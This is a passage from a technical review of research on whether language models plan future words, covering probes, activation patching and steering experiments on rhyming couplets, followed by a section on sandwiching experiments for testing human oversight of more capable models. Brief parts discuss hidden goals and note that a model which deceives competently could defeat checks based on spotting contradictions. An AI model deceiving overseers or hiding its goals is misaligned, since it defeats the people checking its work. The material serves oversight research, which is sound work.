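3. Train a separate linear probe for each layer and position. It computes $\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ma and Rui trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on the other 200.
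4. Score the probe on held-out couplets, both on whether the right word is among its top five and on whether its guess rhymes.
5. Train similar probes on ordinary text, and compare them with a baseline that knows only how common each token is.
6. Compare positions within the couplets, especially the line break and the tokens that follow it.

In ordinary text, probe accuracy fell steadily as the predicted token got further away. At eight tokens ahead, it was no better than the frequency baseline in any layer of the three large models tested. In the couplets, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately than probes predicted tokens eight ahead in ordinary text.

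This comparison is weak on its own, because the last word of a couplet is easier to guess than an arbitrary word. Poems reuse a limited set of rhymes, so a frequency baseline for couplet endings would also score higher than one for general text. Comparing positions avoids this problem, since the probes at every position predict the same words. In ordinary text, a target word is easier to predict from closer positions. In the couplets, probes did worse at the first generated token than at the line break, even though the first generated token is one step closer to the rhyme.

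Ma and Rui measured this advantage as the largest accuracy gap at any layer between the line break and the first generated token. In the Gemma-3 family, the gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

Picking the best layer on the same 200 couplets used to measure the gap inflates it. With that many couplets, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of up to about 0.05. If there were no real advantage and each layer gave an independent result, the largest of 30 gaps would average about two standard errors, or 0.10. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the actual bias is smaller. It could still account for much of the 0.11, but not for the 0.38. Choosing the layer on one set of couplets and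 measuring the gap on another would remove the bias.

### What attention may have copied

Ma and Rui point out that the line-break result can be explained without planning. An attention head at the line break may put much of its weight on "fright" and copy information about that word forward. The activation would then contain the cause of the later rhyme, and a probe could predict the rhyme from it even if the model had not yet chosen one.

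The probe can learn the missing step by itself. If lines ending in "fright" usually lead to lines ending in "night", a probe trained on enough of them can learn this association. It has more than enough parameters to do so, because the matrix $W$ for Gemma-3-27B has 262,208 × 5,376 entries, or about 1.4 billion, and only 1,000 training couplets to fit. Testing on held-out couplets rules out plain memorisation of the training set, but not a learned association between common rhymes, because the same words occur in both sets.

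Copying could also explain why future words are easier to decode from the line break than from the next token. Attention heads may gather information about a finished line at its end, while activations at the next token mostly represent how to start the new one. A larger gap in larger models would then mean only that they copy more. A weaker signal after the line break also doesn't prove that a plan has disappeared, since the model can use attention to retrieve it from the line break when processing later tokens.

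Two further controls would help separate these explanations. The first is a predictor given only the last word of the first line. If it predicts the rhyme as well as the probe does, the activations have added nothing to the prediction. The second control tests the probe on many first lines that end in the same word, such as "fright", where the model ends the second line with "night" in some cases and "light" in others. A probe that can distinguish these cases must be using more than the word "fright". It might still be using the topic of the first line, so this control works best alongside a predictor given the whole line.

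None of these controls can show that the model uses what the probe finds. Ma and Rui tested this by patching the activations and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break.

### Estimating how far ahead information reaches

Some researchers measure the planning horizon without training a probe for particular words. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, summarise the activations over a whole prompt as one code from a fixed list. They do the same for the final activation behind each generated token. They then measure the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

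$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

Suppose each code has two equally common values. If the codes always match, their mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 80% of the time, it is about 0.28 bits, and if they are unrelated, it is 0.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers, about the size of the smallest GPT-3 model, on two artificial tasks. In one, the models continued sentences from an invented grammar. The prompt's activations contained the most information about the next token, and about a fifth as much about the token ten positions after that.

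The other task was to find a path between two points in a network, given a list of its connections. In this task, the information did not fall steadily. On the shorter paths, which had two intermediate points, the prompt's activations held more information about the second point than about the first. This pattern would fit a model that worked backwards from the goal, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that the second point may simply be less uncertain.

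Each network contained two correct paths and one decoy. When a model had found one correct path, its activations on the prompt held more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. With ordinary training, the ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones, and accuracy fell from 92% on short paths to 60% on long ones. The decoy is a useful control because the prompt specifies it too, so the extra information about the unused correct path suggests that the model has distinguished paths that work from one that doesn't.

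Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. Its size depends on how the codes compress the activations. It also can't distinguish a plan from the effect of a prompt that largely determines the answer, such as a list of connections.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this problem by comparing activations with the text so far. They had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". A language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and marked whether each one changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, probes predicted the types of the events that followed.

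They scored the probes by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the event type's frequency for an uninformative one. When predicting the next event, the probes beat this baseline by 0.19 to 0.28, depending on the model. In all four models, the probes stayed above it for at least four events ahead, about a third of an average story.

Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from the words alone. For the next event, the probes trained on activations outperformed the better text predictor by 0.04 to 0.09. That text predictor accounted for 57% to 81% of the probes' gain over the baseline. For events further ahead, the probes did not reliably outperform both text predictors in any model.

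The four-event horizon could therefore arise without a plan. After two characters quarrel, for instance, a reader might expect more changes in their relationship. The advantage in predicting the next event is better evidence that the activations contain information that is hard to get from the text. It could still come from weaknesses in the embeddings, and a stronger text predictor might remove it. Steering one model with a direction from one of these probes changed the mix of events in its stories, but this shows only that the direction can influence them.

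### Games as a check on decoded plans

The rules of a game provide a standard for what should happen next, which stories lack. If a probe reads a future move from a chess network, researchers can check whether the move is legal, whether a strong chess program recommends the same sequence and whether the network goes on to play it. Ma and Rui cite Jenner and colleagues' *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

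Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, would suit a test of backward planning. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and an early move often makes sense only as preparation for a later one. If a probe decodes a planned push, researchers can check whether the moves before it bring the player to the right side of the box. They can also change the decoded push and see whether the earlier moves change too.

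Decoding a correct sequence of moves still doesn't prove that the network planned it. A probe with access to the whole board might work out the next few moves itself, just as a probe for rhymes can learn which words go together. Researchers need to give an equally simple predictor the raw board for comparison, and test whether changing the decoded move alters the network's play.

Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on random legal games of Othello and used probes to recover the board from its activations. The network represented squares that affected the next legal moves better than squares that did not, but probes could read both better than chance. They found that pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to the network's representation of the irrelevant squares, with sharing probably contributing more. Because the games were random, the network had no strategy to learn. A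 probe can therefore recover a detailed and accurate account of a game from a network that has no plan for winning it.

Results from games also transfer poorly to language models. Developers usually train a game network to win or to solve puzzles, which directly rewards looking ahead. In its main training, a language model predicts each next token of existing text, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest reduces the pressure to plan. If the model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from text it wrote itself.

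## Testing whether a decoded plan is used

To test whether a model uses the rhyme information a probe has decoded, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the rhyme changes. If the model also planned backward, the words leading up to the rhyme should change to suit the new ending.

### The rabbit couplet

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

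*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers suppressed features for "rabbit" that they had found in the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a direction for "green", the model ended the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme.

This case is important because suppressing "rabbit" at the line break also changed the words before the rhyme, from "like a starving", which leads up to an animal, to "a powerful", which leads up to "habit". If the model had chosen its rhyme only at the last word, "like a starving" should have stayed in place.

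*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that, in the same work, adding a chosen word's features succeeded 70% of the time across 25 poems, and that in the position test it worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned a word, or the tool may have missed the plan. Success meant only that the chosen word appeared in the line. The evidence that earlier words adapted to it comes from a few examples.

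Researchers at Anthropic have since used a natural language autoencoder to describe Claude Opus 4.6's activations as it wrote a couplet, and the descriptions mentioned the rhyme before the model wrote it. Like a successful probe, this alone doesn't show that the model used the rhyme to plan the line. A causal test would change the rhyme in the description, steer the model with activations reconstructed from the edited text, and check whether the whole line changes to fit the new rhyme.

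### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found their features with a transcoder, which takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. In the cross-layer version they used, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

An attribution graph shows how such features affect each other on one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen describe how to build one. The researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders and adds back whatever the transcoders got wrong, so that the model's output stays the same. She then fixes where each attention head looks and how strongly each normalisation step rescales its input. Everything between features is now linear, and the direct effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$ is

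$$A_{i\to j} = z_i \,(d_i \cdot g_j).$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the activation. The vector $g_j$ measures how much the input to feature $j$ would change per unit change in each entry of the activation at that point. If $z_i$ is 4 and $d_i \cdot g_j$ is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 2 to the input of feature $j$. Chains of such effects connect the prompt to the predicted word.

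The graph cannot show why an attention head attends to particular tokens, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. This is a serious gap for studying rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen had to use separate interventions to find that, in Qwen3, features marking the approaching end of a line make heads attend to the end of the previous line, where the rhyme information is. The graph also counts whatever the transcoders miss as unexplained error, and the effects it shows are exact only for that one prompt under the frozen conditions. Anthropic describes its method as revealing part of what happens inside the model. Researchers therefore use a graph to choose which features to change, and rely on the results of those changes as evidence.

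According to Maar and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders takes days on a powerful graphics processor, even for a model of modest size. Several groups have therefore used simpler tools to look for planning.

### Patching the line break in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui used activation patching with pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear".

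1. Run the "fear" prompt and save the activation at the line break after each layer.
2. Run the "fright" prompt, but at one layer replace the activation at the line break with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish the second line 20 times, and count how many lines rhyme with "fear".
4. Repeat this for every layer, for the last word of the first line, and for four more pairs. This gives 100 samples for each combination of layer and position.

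In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the last word's activation worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Replacing the line break's activation became effective at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of the samples to the new rhyme. Ma and Rui also replaced the activations at all layers at once, which avoids choosing the best layer.

| Model | Redirected by replacing the last word | Redirected by replacing the line break |
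|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The high figures for the last word are unsurprising because, in the first layers, an activation still mostly represents its own token. Replacing the activation for "fright" with the one for "fear" in those layers is almost the same as editing the prompt. The line break is a better test because its token is identical in both prompts. Probes had found rhyme information there in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models too, but Ma and Rui found that changing it had little effect on those models.

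The 63% comes from only five prompt pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui repeatedly resampled the pairs to get a 95% interval of 48 to 78%, but this method tends to produce intervals that are too narrow when there are so few pairs. The half-width of 15 points implies a standard error of about 7.7 points, or 8.6 after correcting for the small number of pairs. Multiplying 8.6 by 2.78, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval from five observations, gives an interval of roughly 39 to 87%. The effect is still clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain.

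A second experiment with more prompts supports the result. Ma and Rui computed steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds from 100 prompts each and tested them on held-out lines. Steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break in layers 30 to 40 produced the intended rhyme 85 to 95% of the time. Steering at the line break had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui then tested how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single attention head there had no measurable effect. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much attention weight each put on the last word at the line break. The top three put at least 95% of their weight on it. Patching these three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected 46% of samples, which is 73% of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

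They also used path patching, which isolates one route through the model. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activation replaced and saved each head's output at the line break. In a fresh run of the "fright" prompt, they inserted the saved outputs for the chosen heads and changed nothing else. Patching five heads this way redirected 57% of samples, about 90% of the full effect. Patching random sets of heads, heads that attended to the comma, or MLP outputs chosen in a similar way redirected none.

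The 90% figure is imprecise. Five heads was the best group size tested, and the rate varied between 44% and 57% for groups of five to nine heads. It fell to 32% with 15 heads. Ma and Rui note that the interval for the recovered share extends past 100%, again because of the small number of pairs. The controls are stronger evidence that these heads matter than the exact percentage is.

These results show that Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information stored at the line break, but not that it has already chosen a word there, because the five heads may only copy forward the ending of the first line. The experiment can't show backward planning either, because Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme. Their printed prompts also include the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a patch could not have changed those words.

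### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues did test the words in between. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using ten families of rhyming words. For each family, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines. The researchers used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and 20 to test them. They added the vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

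In one example, Gemma2 9B answered a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether such changes prepare for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. If the model completes "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light" when there is no first line to rhyme with, the earlier words helped set up the rhyme.

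In this test, all 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning occurs in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

A difference in meaning could explain part of this. Many "-ight" words, such as "light", "night" and "bright", belong to related subjects, so a vector averaged over lines ending in them probably carries some of that subject matter. Steering with it could make the model write about golden things, which would make "light" likely without any plan for the sound. Rhyme families whose words are less related are a better test. In Gemma3 27B, the steered and ordinary rates were similar for each family, which makes a purely topical explanation less likely.

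Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions. Their vectors changed the noun in the answer, such as "eye" or "heart", and shifted the proportions of "an" and "a" before it in the expected direction in all 23 models.

### The accountant and the couplets in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen tested the same choice of article in Qwen3 models, using sentences like the one about the accountant. Of their 458 examples, 353 need "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore measured accuracy on the "an" examples separately. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Among the models with known transcoder features, only the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" examples right.

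They then looked for features that stood for the later noun, such as "accountant". Deleting these made successful models less likely to write "an", and multiplying their strength by five greatly helped the models where they had failed. Neither intervention had much effect on the "a" examples. Two controls make this result more convincing:

- Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions on equal numbers of random active features. Deleting random features occasionally did some harm, but boosting them did not help.
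- They also boosted the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The "accountant" direction might simply resemble the direction for "an" and raise its score directly, in which case fixing the rest would make no difference. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, including ones that promote "an".

The method worked less well on Spanish articles. No model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few features for the planned noun. In Chinese, where a noun determines the measure word before it, swapping noun features produced the intended measure word in up to 52% of cases. That test used only ten sentences, combined in pairs.

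Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the rhyme's sound and boosted those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time; the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes correctly about 60% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, and in these larger models they changed more than random sampling would explain.

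But the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines. In these models, information about the rhyme can influence a line without directing its wording towards the rhyme.

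Shorter plans may be more common. In some couplets, Qwen3-14B relied on features for a particular word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features during simple stories, the model sometimes wrote whole phrases like "had a recurring dream". Even in the best case, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

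### Two different findings about Gemma 2 2B

Jacopin's study of April 2026 originally claimed to reproduce the Haiku result on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small open models with cross-layer transcoders. In one of its prompts, the unfinished last line is "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words rhyming with "about" and added one for "around" at each position in turn. The probability that the model would write "around" next rose to 0.457 when the intervention was at the final token, but stayed near 0.00000005 when it was elsewhere.

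This sharp peak resembles the one in Haiku, but it occurs where the model is about to write the rhyme. Adding a feature for "around" there can make "around" the next word without any planning. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin reported that the same intervention at the line break had no effect in these models. The study therefore reproduces the finding that the effect is concentrated at one position, but not that the model chooses a rhyme before writing the line.

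Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that the same model did not plan its couplets. Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They searched the model's sparse autoencoder features for any that pointed to a future word and influenced the words before it. Features for "habit" influenced the output only immediately before the model wrote that word, so they classified the line as improvised. A plan spread over features that the search missed would have led to the same classification.

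They also applied their procedure to 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the results for the rest were unclear. A feature counts as planning only if it promotes a later token and suppressing it changes the next token, removes the later token and changes something between them. In one task, the model wrote a comma after `sorted(marks`, which they interpreted as preparation to sort by the item numbered 1. When they suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead.

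This test is easier to pass than it seems. Once the model has closed the bracket, the rest of the program changes anyway, so one altered token can satisfy all three conditions on suppression. A stricter test would compare the feature with others that alter the same next token but are unrelated to "1".

In another example, where the task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues traced preparation for the "2" in `(n+2)` back to the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing a feature at that word changed the program, but the feature could not have represented a plan for this formula. The word appears to come from the standard opening "Write a function to find", so the model had not yet read what it had to compute.

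### What the studies disagree about

The intervention studies measured different things at different positions.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Effect on words before the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features at the line break | They suited the new rhyme in published examples |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3 | Whole activations at single tokens | Not measured |
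| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | One token, with an average difference | They made the new rhyme likelier |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3 up to 14B | Rhyme features at the end of line one | They changed without favouring the new rhyme |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Features at every position | No words left to write before the rhyme |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for future words | No planning found in the carrot couplet |

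The studies mostly agree on where open models store rhyme information. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's results. Size alone does not explain this, because Gemma2 9B shows the effect and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. The other models may still be able to plan, since a model can leave the information at the last word of line one and retrieve it from there while writing line two.

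The dispute over how large a model must be to plan comes partly from what each study counts as planning. Maar and colleagues looked for a shift towards the right article, while Hanna and Ameisen required the model to choose it reliably. A small model could shift slightly towards "an" before "accountant" and still choose "a" every time. Hanna and Ameisen also found features that suggest partial planning in smaller models, even though those models often failed.

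Jacopin found that six methods without transcoders, including patching and average differences, could not redirect a rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. The apparent conflict with the steering results of Maar and colleagues may come from differences between the tests. Jacopin intervened at the end of the prompt and required one particular word, while Maar and colleagues intervened at the end of the first line and accepted any word with the right sound. The corrected version of Jacopin's paper limits the claim to the six methods tested.

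Maar and colleagues found that open models, including Qwen3, choose the words in a line to prepare for its rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in the Qwen3 family. Differences between their tests may explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and compared the result with chance, so even weak preparation would show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line, which could hide a small benefit from the earlier words. Running both tests on the same lines would show whether this explains the different results.

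### How an intervention can mislead

A strong enough intervention can produce a word whether or not the model had planned it. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied rhyme features by seven in their couplet experiment. When they boosted features for the approaching end of a line, the model sometimes rhymed over and over, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Nainani and colleagues found that strong suppression could turn a program into nonsense, and marked such cases "can't say". Researchers should report results at several intervention strengths and the share of outputs that still make sense.

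Even at normal strength, a patch can create a state that never occurs in ordinary use. After Ma and Rui patched the line break, the model had "fright" stored at one token and information about "fear" at the next. They acknowledge that the stored rhyme might influence the output only when someone inserts it. But they also found that after about layer 30, replacing the last word hardly changes the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. This is evidence against that possibility, because it suggests that the later layers normally get the rhyme information from somewhere else. A direct test would remove the rhyme information from the line break in an ordinary run and check whether the model still rhymes.

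Controls also have to match the position under test. Ma and Rui replaced activations with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence, and neither replacement produced the new rhyme. But they ran these controls only at the last word, in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. At the line break, the best controls are the random heads.

Success on rhymes doesn't establish a general ability to plan. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried much of the information about the rhyme. In the first of their four detailed examples, steering raised the steered continuation's score relative to the original from −2.6 to 5.48. Copying the output of just these two heads raised it to 4.61, 89% of the way. Yet the same heads contributed little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen also found separate mechanisms for separate tasks, and expect models to learn planning one kind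 of case at a time, starting with those that reduce their training error most.

### Frontier models and longer plans

The Haiku couplet remains the strongest evidence of planning several words ahead in a commercial model. Haiku was the small model in Anthropic's range, and the open models in these experiments have at most 70 billion parameters, so the results don't establish how often the most capable current models plan, or how far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size in Qwen3, but planning several words ahead was still rare at 14 billion parameters.

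None of these experiments tests a plan that covers a whole paragraph or a series of actions. Maar and colleagues point to one possible case of such a plan, in which models given a hint towards a wrong answer write several steps of reasoning that justify that answer. The answer seems to shape the text before it, but the model could be following the hint in the prompt as it writes, without storing a plan. To test for a plan, researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of the answer and see whether the reasoning changed to support the new answer.

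A hidden goal is even harder to study, because it might affect many decisions without ever appearing as a word. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting an attribution graph from a direction that represents an action, such as refusing a request, and tracing what contributed to it. The researcher would first have to find such a direction and show that changing it changes the action.

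## Setting up a sandwiching experiment

The people supervising a model often can't tell good work from bad, which would make a hidden goal more harmful. To someone with no legal training, a wrong answer about hearsay evidence may look as good as a right one.

Sandwiching tests supervision methods on tasks that experts can still check. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a forum post calling for work on existing models that outperform, or could outperform, people at a particular task.

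### The three roles

The name refers to the model's position between two groups of people, whose roles Bowman and colleagues describe as follows:

- The weak evaluator understands the task and tries in good faith to get it done well, but lacks some of the knowledge or skill needed to do it or to check it.
- The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't reliably apply it in the way the evaluator wants.
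- The expert can tell whether the result is right, and sees it only at the end, to score it.

The evaluators may use any tool except experts' help or existing writing on the subject. In Cotra's version, the evaluators prompt or train the model until they are convinced that it does the job well, and experts check the result only after that. Researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method and try again. They want a method that works the first time, before any expert has checked the result, because nobody could check the work of a model that surpasses every expert.

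Bowman and colleagues made the sandwiching experiment easier to run. They let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and they used an existing answer key in place of experts. Using a key limits the study to questions with a settled answer, and it can't show how much an expert could have achieved with the same model.

### The first experiment with people

Bowman and colleagues ran their experiment in 2022 with an Anthropic chat model of 52 billion parameters. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are out of date, but later studies still use the design.

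One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions that range from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes. Every question in both tasks had four answer options.

Five people worked on each of the two tasks, but the researchers dropped one from each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without the model, far above the other participants and above the model itself. The design calls for weak evaluators, which justifies excluding them, but doing so also removes people whom the model might have failed to help. The remaining four in each group answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

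| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert estimate | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than people or the model alone. If participants tended to miss the same questions, each individual human score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The 10-point lead over the best-prompted model is therefore less certain than the 18- and 28-point gains over people working alone.

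Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A real overseer doesn't get this feedback. The feedback probably didn't raise the scores much, since accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second half of the questions.

### Choosing the task, the handicap and the help

The model should know more than the evaluator, because she doesn't need its help with a task she can do herself. But she should be able to follow its explanations. If she can't follow them at all, she can only decide whether to trust the model. A pilot that measures how well the evaluator and the model each perform alone will usually show whether the task is suitable.

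Researchers can make an evaluator weak in several ways, which leave her with different means of checking.

| Handicap | Example | What she can still check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledge | A lay person answers questions about evidence law | Whether the model contradicts itself | She happens to know some answers |
| Less time | She has five minutes for a long story | Whether a quotation is really in the story | She reads unusually fast |
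| A hidden text | The model reads a whole paper, and she reads only the abstract | Whether a claim fits the abstract | She already knows the subject |

In the QuALITY task, participants often checked the model's work by asking for a quotation and looking for it in the story, which was a source they could trust. They had no such source on MMLU because they couldn't search the web, so the two tasks tested different kinds of oversight.

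The help might be a plain conversation, web search, a checklist, or a debate between two copies of the model. Researchers should fix the form of help in advance. They should also give the unaided group the same amount of time, as in tests of audit tools.

A study needs to compare the team of evaluator and model with the evaluator alone, the model alone, and an expert or answer key. The model should get good prompts when tested alone, because weak ones make the team's advantage look larger. On MMLU, the team outscored the model by 18 points when the model was asked questions directly and by 10 when it was given the best prompting.

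A sandwiching experiment also needs a comparison with plain deference, where the evaluator accepts the model's answer and so scores the same as the model. Some studies instead make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, which lowers the accuracy of deference to 50%. This gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but it also removes the evaluator's good reason to trust the model, and in real use that trust is part of the problem.

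### Performance gap recovered

Researchers often report how much of the distance between the unaided evaluator and the ceiling a method closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{assisted} - \text{unaided}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{unaided}}.$$

If an evaluator scores 60% alone and 72% with help, and the ceiling is 85%, the method recovers 12 of 25 points, or 48%. But if the model alone scores 75%, accepting all its answers would recover 15 points, or 60%, so the evaluator does worse with the method than she would by simply deferring to the model.

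By this measure, participants in the 2022 experiment recovered 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU figure depends on a ceiling of 90%, which the benchmark's creators had guessed a committee of experts would score. With a ceiling of 95%, the figure would be 48%. The measure is also unstable when the gap is small. If the evaluator alone scores 80% and the ceiling is 85%, one extra point of accuracy adds 20 points to the gap recovered. Researchers should therefore also publish the accuracies used to calculate it.

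### A high score without any checking

Beating both the person and the model sounds like proof of oversight, but an evaluator can do it without examining a single answer. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, she scores 40 + 60 × 0.25 = 55%. Then she gets a model that is right 70% of the time. She keeps her own answer when she knows it and otherwise takes the model's:

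$$40 + 60 \times 0.70 = 82\%.$$

This is how 100 questions would turn out:

| | Right when the model is right | Right when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the answer (40 questions) | 28 of 28 | 12 of 12 |
| She doesn't know it (60 questions) | 42 of 42 | 0 of 18 |

She accepted every error the model made on questions she couldn't answer, and these are the errors that oversight has to catch. If she knows a share $k$ of the answers and the model's accuracy is $m$, her lead over the model is $k(1-m)$. Here that is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percentage points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, she scores 97% and her lead shrinks to two points. The lead would be smaller still if the questions she could answer were also the ones the model finds easy.

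The same strategy could produce the 2022 score on MMLU. People who get 57.2% of four-option questions right know about 43% of the answers, if they guess the rest. If they instead took the other answers from a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they would score about 76%, close to the participants' 75.4%. The calculation is rough, because people often half-know an answer and the model probably did worse on the questions they found hard. We don't know whether the participants used this strategy, but they could have reached their score without any skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

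In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this strategy in the original conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best on questions where they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. Participants were also right less often when they had reset the conversation, which they could do to cross-examine the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

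QuALITY showed no such pattern. Nobody could already know the answers to questions about an unfamiliar story, so the strategy would have been of little use there.

Recchia and colleagues are right to say only that deference may explain some of the gain on MMLU. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same correlation even if every conversation helped. Their tests also treat the 399 answers as independent, although four people produced them by answering the same 100 questions. The reported p-values (0.013 to 0.042) therefore probably overstate the evidence.

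### Two experiments with questions few people could answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. Each question had two options and concerned contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, describes the preliminary experiment in full. 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5. They spent a median of seven minutes per question. They had no web access but received tips from the 2022 participants, such as to ask about each option separately. They scored 55% alone and 71% with the model, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

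Each participant answered four questions, and the model's original answer was wrong on one of them. Participants corrected 72 of these 192 wrong answers. Their overall score was 71%, so they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, which is more than they corrected.

In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both, which is much closer to real oversight. But Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

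Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% overall and the other participants scored 69%, but the planned tests showed no significant advantage. They were also more accurate than the other participants on questions where the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

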